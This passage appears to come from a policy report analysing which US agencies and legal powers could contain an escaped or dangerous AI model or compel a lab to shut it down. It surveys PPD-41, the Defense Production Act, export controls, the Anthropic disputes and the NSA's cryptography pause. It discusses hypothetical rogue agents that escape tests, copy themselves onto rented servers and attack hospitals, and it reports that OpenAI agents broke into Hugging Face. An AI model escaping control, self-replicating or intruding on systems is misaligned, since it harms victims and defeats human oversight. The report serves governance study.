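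A lab whose new model finds a serious software flaw could report it to CISA, the NSA or the Treasury's clearinghouse. The Department of Homeland Security has also planned a separate centre for sharing information about AI threats, according to ExecutiveGov. If the model found the flaw by breaking into somebody's server, the FBI and the Force would also want to know. This overlap is not a serious problem if the agencies share information with each other, but the record from SolarWinds suggests that they do so slowly.

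Clayton's two roles also overlap. Under PPD-41, Clayton leads one line of effort as Director of National Intelligence, and the FBI and CISA lead the others. But Clayton also chairs the Force, and in that role coordinates the whole government's dealings with the lab. Nobody seems to have said which arrangement applies if a significant cyber incident involves an AI company. In practice the agencies would probably defer to the Force because it reports directly to the president. CISA, which has the most experience helping victims, has had no visible part in the Force.

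CISA's other difficulty is staffing. It has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, and the president's budget proposes to cut a further $707 million, according to Michelle Nie of CNAS. The administration has also forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. An acting chief was still running CISA in November 2026, when an internal memo set out new priorities (Geller 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). That month, CISA also told its staff what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

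An understaffed agency can still take calls, but it will struggle to send a team to a lab while also helping a dozen victims, as a fast-moving agent might require. The June order required the personnel office to widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, and Kupor's place among the Force's leaders might help. But few people understand both frontier models and incident response, and the labs can pay them far more than the government does.

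### Jobs without an owner

The most serious gap is in technical judgement during an incident. Somebody has to tell the president's advisers whether an escaped model is a nuisance or a danger to the country, and that person should not work for the lab. CAISI could probably do this for a model it has already tested, and the NSA could judge a model's hacking ability. But neither PPD-41 nor the June order gives either agency this job, and an unreleased research model may be new to both.

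Nobody has clear responsibility for warning outsiders whose systems an AI agent has accessed. CISA can alert organisations that share a weakness, as it did after SolarWinds, but only the lab's logs show which systems the agent reached. A small company with no security team might never find out that its systems were among them. Someone in government should be able to ask the lab for a list of everyone affected and check that each of them has been warned.

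No federal agency is responsible for deciding whether to restart the model. When a cyber incident affects only one federal agency, the annex to PPD-41 lets that agency decide whether to restart its own systems. Private companies have always made the same decision for themselves, as Colonial did. That is reasonable enough for a pipeline, since the company wants the fuel to flow and the attacker is someone else. But a lab that restarts a model that has escaped puts people outside the company at risk.

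The president could fix part of this without Congress, because PPD-41 is a presidential directive. An amendment could name a lead agency for control incidents and make clear that officials can warn victims without waiting for the company whose model did the damage. CISA would be the natural choice to help the victims and CAISI to assess the model, with the FBI joining if there were signs of a crime. CISA and CAISI would need more staff, and they would still need the lab's agreement or a separate legal power to have the model switched off.

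## Overruling a lab that disagrees

A lab may want to keep running a model that officials consider dangerous, or to withdraw one that they consider essential. If officials can't persuade the lab, they need the power to compel it.

As of December 2026, no federal law plainly lets an official order a private company to switch off an AI model because the model is dangerous, although new shutdown powers are under discussion. Officials would have to use laws that Congress wrote to deal with munitions factories, foreign enemies, telephone networks or criminals. The Trump administration used such laws against Anthropic twice in 2026, once to try to reduce the number of people who had the company's models and once to try to loosen the limits on the government's own use of them.

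### Can the president simply order it?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills because their workers were about to strike. No statute authorised the seizure, so Truman relied on the general powers of the presidency. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

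Judges still use a three-part test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. It depends on what Congress has done:

- Congress has authorised the action. The president's power is then at its greatest, and a challenge will usually fail.
- Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the outcome may depend on how urgent the situation is.
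- Congress has ruled it out, openly or by implication. The president's power is then at its "lowest ebb" and must come from a part of the Constitution that Congress cannot override.

Truman's seizure fell into the last category. Congress had considered letting presidents seize strikebound plants in 1947 and had decided against it.

Suppose an escaped model is breaking into hospital computers, and the lab's executives refuse to shut it down because they expect to regain control within hours. The president orders them to switch it off but cites no statute. Congress has neither given the president that power nor clearly withheld it, so the order would probably fall into the zone of twilight. The government could point to the attack in progress and the president's duty to defend the country, and a judge might well let the order stand for a few days. The lab's case would improve as the emergency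 faded. By the third month, with the model contained and the order still in force, the government would have trouble explaining why it had not asked Congress for a law.

The company could also argue that Congress implicitly ruled out the order by granting only detailed, conditional powers over exports and procurement. That argument seems weaker than the steel companies' was, because Congress wrote most of those laws before people worried about escaped AI models.

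A court victory might come too late to matter. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. If a lab's case took as long, its model would be off for those eight weeks even if the lab won, and that might be all the government wanted.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is most useful when the government wants a model and the lab won't supply it. The act's first title lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts for materials and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Presidents have delegated this power, so an official at the Pentagon or the Commerce Department can sign the order. A company normally has ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject it, but after a disaster, officials can cut that to six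 hours. An executive who wilfully refuses risks a fine and up to a year in prison.

In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), threatened to use the act against Anthropic. He warned that if the company did not accept "all lawful uses" of its models, the Pentagon might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply them without restrictions. The threat is recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth ultimately used a different measure against the company.

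If the Pentagon had gone ahead, the case might have depended on what counts as the product. The act's regulations let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. But the court found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon could have replied that it was ordering the same model on different terms. A lab would have a better case if the government demanded a model without its trained-in safeguards, because someone would have to build that model.

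The act is a poor tool for shutting a model down, since an order to supply something is nearly the opposite of an order to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests a possible indirect route, in which the government could monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training and so effectively ban training elsewhere. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges disagreement over whether this is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Such a monopoly would not stop an agent already running on someone else's servers.

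The president also cannot use the act to take over a lab. The original version allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. While the power was still available, Truman's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the steel crisis.

The rest of the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. Congress moved the date from September 30 in a stopgap funding law, using wording drafted in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The same provisions lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. A pending bill would extend the act by five years. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, although they can arguably place new orders under some they have already signed. Unless Congress extends the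 act again, a lab that receives its first priority contract on December 12 could therefore probably refuse it. An agency that expects to need a lab's help in an emergency would be wise to sign a priority contract with it beforehand.

### Emergency economic powers and section 706

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. The threat must come largely from abroad, so the act suits the theft of model weights by a foreign group. The Treasury could freeze the thief's assets and penalise companies that rented servers to the thief.

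Using the act against an American lab is harder. The government's lawyers would need to find a foreign interest, such as an overseas customer or investor. They would also need to show that the danger came from abroad, which is difficult if the model escaped from a test in San Francisco. The act also protects the exchange of information. In 2020 two federal judges relied on those protections when they blocked restrictions on TikTok, and a lab could argue that its model's answers are information too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, so the justices seem unlikely to read an unwritten power over AI models into it.

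Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 seems closer to a power to shut a lab's systems down. If the president proclaims a war or the threat of one, the government can close or take over facilities for wire communication, though it must compensate the owners. For radio, a national emergency is enough. Whether a data centre is a wire communication facility is unsettled, and no president has used the section to shut down part of the internet.

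Even a lawful order under section 706 would be crude. Disconnecting a data centre would leave the model running inside and cut off the centre's other customers, possibly including hospitals and banks. That might be justified if an agent were attacking outsiders and nobody could isolate it. But a cloud provider can usually disconnect a single customer, so the government would need section 706 only if both the lab and the provider refused.

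### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in a letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the order applied to any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. That night the company disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

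The government did not publish the letter or explain its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent many such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere. The licence requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

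Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible jailbreak of Fable 5, whose safeguards limit its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic may have been right, but outsiders can't check because the government has not released its evidence. By November the company had released newer versions of both models, so the restriction evidently did not keep either line off the market permanently.

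The letter got the lab to act quickly. One department sent it, without involving a judge or relying on a declared emergency, and two of the world's most capable models were offline the same night. Challenging it in court would have been difficult because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had violated the Constitution, or that it had gone beyond the statute because finding software flaws is very different from building a nuclear weapon.

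The letter would have been much less useful against an escape. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept training and testing both models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a research environment, with no foreign customer involved. A letter like this could even hinder containment by locking out foreign engineers who know the model well. Commerce could avoid that by exempting the lab's responders, if it thought to do so in time.

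### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a defence contract worth up to $200 million, which the company won in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either.

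On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the DPA. These threats contradict each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as too dangerous to use in one case and as essential in the other. Anthropic refused on February 26.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letters arrived on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, whose memo supplied the Pentagon's reasons for the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about new contract language and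 wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The letters cited two laws. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert those systems. The Secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 procurement security law. A company notified of an exclusion under it has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the decision (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic went to two courts, including the D.C. Circuit, on March 9 and got opposite results.

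In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and struck it down on August 27. The government's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo, which was dated three days after the public announcements. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and broken the procurement statute. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

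The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, and on April 8 it declined to suspend the second designation while the case went on. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about the models the military would need three months later, which might be completely different from the ones it had.

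On September 25 the court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, with Henderson dissenting. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk that the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

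The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems, but Anthropic may still run Claude and sell it to others. Losing government business can cost a lab a lot of money, and Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts might run to billions of dollars. But the main limit of procurement exclusion as a way to overrule a lab is that it cannot make the lab turn a model off or keep one on. It can at most frighten the lab into agreeing, which failed in February.

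The administration also tried to stop Anthropic from leaving too soon. Hegseth said the company would continue to serve the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful. Neither man's post cited a law that required Anthropic to help. The company had repeatedly offered to assist with the transition, so the dispute did not settle whether such a law existed.

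If a version of Claude running on military systems were dangerous, the evidence about deployed models suggests that only the military could switch it off. Anthropic's real bargaining power is that it can decline to supply the next model, and Katsas's question in May suggests that he saw this.

### Warrants and court orders

A court order can allow the government to act on a private company's computers without its consent. In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email program, and left behind web shells, small pieces of code that let them return. Many owners removed the web shells, but hundreds did not. In April a federal judge in Houston gave the FBI a warrant to remove them. Agents connected to each server through the hackers' web shell, copied the web shell as evidence and sent a command that made the server delete it. They tried to notify the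 owners only afterwards.

The operation was narrow. The FBI did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious code. The owners had no reason to object to losing a web shell, and agents could predict what deleting it would do.

A similar warrant might help if a rogue AI agent had copied itself onto victims' servers. But the AI could move while the FBI was still drafting its application, and deleting it might break something the victim needed. A search warrant also requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime or something connected with one. When a model acts without instructions, there may have been no crime. At the lab, federal agents with a warrant could in principle seize the servers that held the model, but they would need the company's staff to identify them among many thousands.

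Courts can sometimes order a company to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal judges issue orders that support their other decisions. In February 2016 the Justice Department used it to get an order requiring Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order. Six weeks later the FBI found another way into the phone and the department dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether a technology company must write code for the government. A lab that already has a shutdown command would have a weaker objection than Apple did, because it would not have to build anything.

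The government can also ask a judge for an injunction, an order to do something or to stop. If the danger is immediate, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without hearing the other side. In 2011 the Justice Department used this procedure against Coreflood, a network of computers that criminals had infected, and got permission to send the machines a command that stopped the malicious program.

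An injunction would probably be the best tool for a dispute over a shutdown. A judge could limit it to one model, hear from the lab's engineers within days and lift it when the danger had passed. But the government needs legal grounds to request one. Fraud laws provided them against Coreflood, but there is no equivalent for a lab that has lost control of a model without breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission can seek an injunction against unfair or deceptive business practices, which might work if a lab had misled the public about its safeguards. A company could also sue if an agent had damaged its systems, but it would need evidence from the lab's logs.

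### Whether the existing powers are enough

The June restriction is the best evidence that they are. Commerce took two models off the market with one letter. A government that is also a customer, investigator and export regulator has many other ways to put pressure on a company, so it may seldom need to give a formal order. But the June letter worked largely because Anthropic chose to comply at once and switch the models off for everyone. A lab willing to verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and one whose problem was an internal research model could have obeyed the letter in full and changed very little.

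The powers may be too slow, since few officials could find the right statute, draft an order and have it signed in the five and a half hours that OpenAI took to begin its shutdown. Speed matters less in a dispute over restarting a model, when a court has time to hold a hearing. Officials could save time by preparing draft orders and warrant applications in advance, but this would not give the Justice Department grounds to sue a lab that had broken no law, so the powers also seem too narrow.

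The broadest powers are also the easiest to abuse. Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". The Brennan Center noted that some people wondered whether the Pentagon feud was behind Commerce's restrictions on the company's models in June, although the administration's allies denied this. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the act into a general tool of economic intervention under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. In October the administration announced it would use the act to boost petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

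Defenders of the Pentagon reply that it had a real problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Two of the three appeals judges evidently took this risk seriously. It is somewhat reassuring that the courts stopped part of what the administration tried, but the final decision in California took six months and the two courts still disagree.

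Outsiders have no good way to tell a safety order from a punishment if the government publishes neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic, the target of both actions, does not object to the power itself. In June it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Such a law, with written reasons and a hearing within days, would probably constrain officials more than the present mixture does, while still letting them act on a model that never leaves the lab.

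### The compulsory powers compared

| Power | What it can make a lab do | Who signs | How fast | What could defeat it in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order citing no statute | In theory, switch a model off or keep it running | The president | Immediately | *Youngstown*, especially once the emergency has passed |
| Defense Production Act | Supply a model or service to the government | The president or a department with delegated power | Six hours after a disaster, otherwise ten or fifteen working days | The lab does not supply that product; the act has lapsed |
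| IEEPA | Stop dealing with particular foreigners | The president, then the Treasury | Immediately, once there is a declared emergency | No foreign threat or interest; the protection for information |
| Export controls | Cut off foreign nationals' access | The Commerce Department | Hours | Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution |
| Section 706 | Close communication links | The president, after proclaiming war or the threat of it | Hours, but untested | No war or threat of war; a data centre may not count |
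| Supply-chain exclusion | Nothing directly; it loses government business | The Secretary of War or another agency head | Days to weeks | Retaliation, lack of due process, skipped procedures |
| Search warrant | Let agents search, copy, seize and sometimes delete | A judge, at the Justice Department's request | Hours to days | No probable cause; a search wider than the warrant |
| Injunction | Stop or start a specific activity | A judge, at the request of the government or a victim | A day or so for a temporary order | No law that gives grounds to sue |

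## What intelligence agencies and the armed forces may do

Even if an AI incident threatened the whole country, the armed forces would not necessarily take command. Inside the United States, the military normally helps at the request of a civilian agency, which stays in charge. The National Security Agency (NSA) may spy on foreign governments, but it generally needs an American lab's consent or a court order to look inside the lab's systems.

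The NSA had a good deal of influence over the labs in late 2026. They reportedly stopped a whole line of research at its request, although nobody has cited a law that required them to.

### Troops at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps or Space Force to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers therefore can't ordinarily search a lab, seize its servers or arrest its engineers.

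Switching off a dangerous model isn't obviously law enforcement, so a government lawyer could argue that the act doesn't apply. But even if that argument removed the prohibition, soldiers would still need a legal power to enter private property and disconnect the machines. If the government had a warrant, FBI agents could carry it out.

The usual route for military help is what the Pentagon calls defense support of civil authorities. A civilian agency makes a request, and the Pentagon considers whether the help would be legal, what it would cost and whether it would leave the forces less ready to fight. After a hurricane, for example, FEMA might ask for helicopters. The crews still take orders from their own officers, but FEMA decides what it needs them to do. In an AI incident, CISA could ask for military network specialists to help a hospital that an AI agent had broken into, though the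 hospital could refuse their help.

A local commander may use "immediate response authority" to save lives, prevent suffering or limit serious property damage when civilian officials ask for help and there is no time to consult superiors. The commander must review within 72 hours whether the help is still necessary. If a rogue AI agent shut down a town's water plant, a nearby base could send water tankers that afternoon. Pentagon policy does not let commanders use this authority to compel civilians, so the base could not send soldiers to shut down a data centre against its owner's wishes.

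The Insurrection Act is the broadest exception. It lets the president use troops to suppress a rebellion, or to enforce federal law when resistance makes it impracticable to do so through the ordinary courts. Judges have traditionally given presidents wide discretion to decide whether those conditions exist. President George H. W. Bush invoked the act during the 1992 Los Angeles riots at the request of California's governor.

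The Insurrection Act would be a poor fit for a lab that refused to switch off a model, because the courts would be open and the troops would still need a law to enforce. The act also requires the president to order the insurgents to disperse, which suggests that Congress did not have software in mind. A president might have better grounds to invoke it if attacks by AI agents led to blackouts and riots, but the soldiers would then be keeping order in the streets while engineers dealt with the model.

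### Military operations abroad

Cyber Command, the part of the military that attacks and defends computer networks, has much more freedom outside the country. In 2018 Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may carry out cyber operations, including secret ones, to defend the United States, and that it may respond to a foreign power's attack on an American company. The same law approved proportionate action in foreign networks against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran if any of them waged an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of cyberattacks against the US government or people. A single theft from a lab might not amount to such a campaign.

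These operations need approval from the president or an official delegated to decide. The orders then pass down the military chain of command, and the lab has no say in them. This is one of the few parts of the response to an AI incident that the government clearly commands.

### What the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence may do

The NSA's two main jobs are collecting foreign signals intelligence and protecting national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition of those systems as ones operated by or for the federal government that involve intelligence, codes, military command or weapons. A lab's own training cluster is not normally one of them, so the NSA's role there is to advise. In the NSA's October press release on control incidents, for example, the agency and its partners "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt the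 recommended practices.

The rules on Americans' data also protect companies, because a corporation formed in the United States normally counts as a "US person". The government would generally need an order from a special court to target a lab's communications for electronic surveillance, and the court can issue one only if there is probable cause to believe that the lab is a foreign power or its agent. A lab plainly does not become either one because its model has escaped. The NSA may come across information about a lab while watching foreign spies, but the rules limit how long it can keep that information and whom it can tell. The lab can remove most of these obstacles by handing over its logs or inviting the NSA's engineers in.

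The Director of National Intelligence sets the intelligence agencies' priorities but has no general power over private companies. Jay Clayton's influence over the labs comes mainly from chairing the Super Intelligence Force and having access to the president.

With a few exceptions, such as nuclear weapon designs, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If Anthropic's staff find a weakness in an encryption method using the company's own money, their finding isn't automatically classified. But the NSA can classify its assessment of the finding, and then only people with a security clearance and a need to know may read that assessment. During an incident, a lab might tell the government everything it knows, while its engineers, many of them foreign nationals, might not be allowed to learn what the government concluded.

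### Stolen weights and a runaway model

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights to a data centre in its own country. The lab can close the hole in its network, but it would probably commit a crime by breaking into the thief's server to delete the copy. The NSA can search for the copy, perhaps using the lab's description of the files, and Cyber Command can try to delete it or disrupt the servers.

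Officials would find it hard to confirm that an attack had destroyed every copy of the stolen weights, since a competent thief would keep a second copy offline. Attacking another nuclear power's data centre could also start a larger conflict, so officials might prefer to leave the weights alone and watch how the thief uses them. They would almost certainly classify that decision, and the lab might never learn of it.

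Suppose an agent escapes from a test and copies itself to servers it has rented in Virginia and Oregon, with no foreign government involved. The NSA would have nobody it could freely monitor, and Cyber Command would have no foreign target. The lab and the cloud companies would have to stop the agent, perhaps with help from the FBI and a judge. The military could lend specialists to a civilian agency, but no published plan names the agency that should ask for them.

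If the agent also runs a copy on a rented server in Ireland, Cyber Command might have authority to act against that copy but not against the two in the United States, even if all three were working together. Other countries would also object to an American military operation on their soil.

Foreign hackers already exploit the line between domestic and foreign networks. General Paul Nakasone, who then led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told senators in 2021 that adversaries were operating from servers inside the United States, where his agencies could not watch them. In the first hours of an incident, nobody may know whether a foreign state is behind an AI agent's behaviour. Officials would be tempted to assume that one is, because that would let them use their strongest powers.

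### The December cryptography episode

The encryption that protects bank payments and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the NSA and CAISSI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

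The government's cyber response directive names no lead agency for a dangerous capability that a lab finds in testing. In practice the NSA took the lead here, probably because it knows more about cryptography than any other agency.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a New York Times account summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency reportedly also asked them to limit any further research to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Anthropic paused in October, and Google and OpenAI followed in November, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report.

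The accounts disagree on some points. Wheatley also describes an "order" to stop that came just before the NSA's public warning of December 2, but an order that late can't explain a pause that began in October. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had complied. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November and quotes Chen's warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Chen may have acted because of the NSA's request, that fear, or both.

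The public part of the episode began on November 30, when Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical attack against two "post-quantum" standards, newer forms of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On December 2 the NSA advised the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Its press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

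The NSA's warning, which urged people to adopt the new standards faster, concerned an unpublished discovery about encryption already in use. Readers were understandably confused, because a leading lab had just published a separate attack on the new standards.

Eight technology companies backed the NSA's advice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the day of the warning, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, posted that the company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal". He pointed to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds. The Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used standard. Bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value.

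In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the federal post-quantum standards, were unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers, and posed no immediate threat to the public.

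The companies committed to moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also committed not to publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. They were strengthening the safeguards on the models they sell and those they use themselves, to prevent the models from helping anyone find new ways to break common encryption.

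OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause. They also did not agree to get security clearances for their researchers, let the NSA approve future work, or show it new findings before anyone else. They defended testing models for the ability to develop cryptographic attacks, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read this as opposition to limits on American companies. Still, a safeguard that stops a lab's own models from developing attacks could have much the same effect as a pause, depending on who can switch it off.

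The government's position remained unsettled. On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering mandatory clearances for researchers and a first look at any new code-breaking discovery. The next day, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported that industry leaders and independent experts thought such controls would hurt national security. On December 8, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI. The evidence for that request still comes largely from unnamed sources.

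### Requests that carry no order

If the reports are right, the NSA got at least three powerful companies to stop profitable or prestigious work without going to court, even though it had no legal power over them. The labs probably agreed because they were worried too, having brought the problem to the government themselves, and because they could stop this research without taking a product off the market.

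The three companies also had reason to fear saying no. In June a Commerce Department letter had led Anthropic to take two models offline the same night, and all three want government business. Nobody outside the talks can tell how much of their cooperation was voluntary. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the NSA asked a lab to shut down a model it believed was safe.

American cryptographers faced something similar in the late 1970s, when the NSA worried about academic papers on codes and an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing some of them might break export law. A study group later recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication but remain free to ignore its advice. The terms of that arrangement were public, whereas the 2026 request has no published definition of the forbidden research, no end date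 and no way to appeal. A lab would also struggle to challenge the request in court, because the government could reply that the lab was always free to refuse.

A request binds only those who agree to it. If the dates in the Reuters report are right, Anthropic stopped about a month before its two main rivals. Some experts quoted in the report say the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones, so a two-month pause could use up much of the lead if Chinese labs were working on the same mathematics. That may be why Anthropic's researchers were reportedly so frustrated.

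The government would find it difficult to turn the request into an order. It can require a clearance from anyone who wants to see its secrets, but it has no obvious power to require one from a mathematician working on a company's own problem. It would need a contract, export controls or a new law, and limits on publishing mathematics would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert quoted by Wheatley, said, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Clearances could also shut foreign researchers out of work they had started.

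SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) reports that in June Collin Hogue-Spears of the security firm Black Duck called voluntary cooperation "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". The Commerce letter arrived nine days after that article, so this limit may be less firm than Hogue-Spears thought.

The NSA's request for a pause is easier to justify than the secrecy around it. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a weakness, which could help an attacker. They would give away much less by disclosing that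 the NSA had asked for a pause, which kinds of research it covered and when it would end.

### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response" but does not assign the job to anyone, and the term does not appear anywhere else in the public text. President Trump issued the memorandum on June 5 to the heads of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the FBI and several other departments.

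The definition also fits an escaped model poorly. It covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", including malfunctions and attacks. Stolen weights probably count as data loss. But an agent that breaks out of a test and attacks a bank may show no drop in performance, so officials would have to call its behaviour a malfunction to apply the definition.

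The memorandum also provided for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign the roles. That would help officials who can read it, but a lab's duty engineer would still need to know whom to call. The government could publish that contact without revealing secrets.

The memorandum's clearest rule on control is that agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or significantly change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule makes sense in wartime, but it leaves the military to contain such a system by itself. The memorandum calls for AI that officials can monitor and correct, but has no separate plan for an incident in which they can't.

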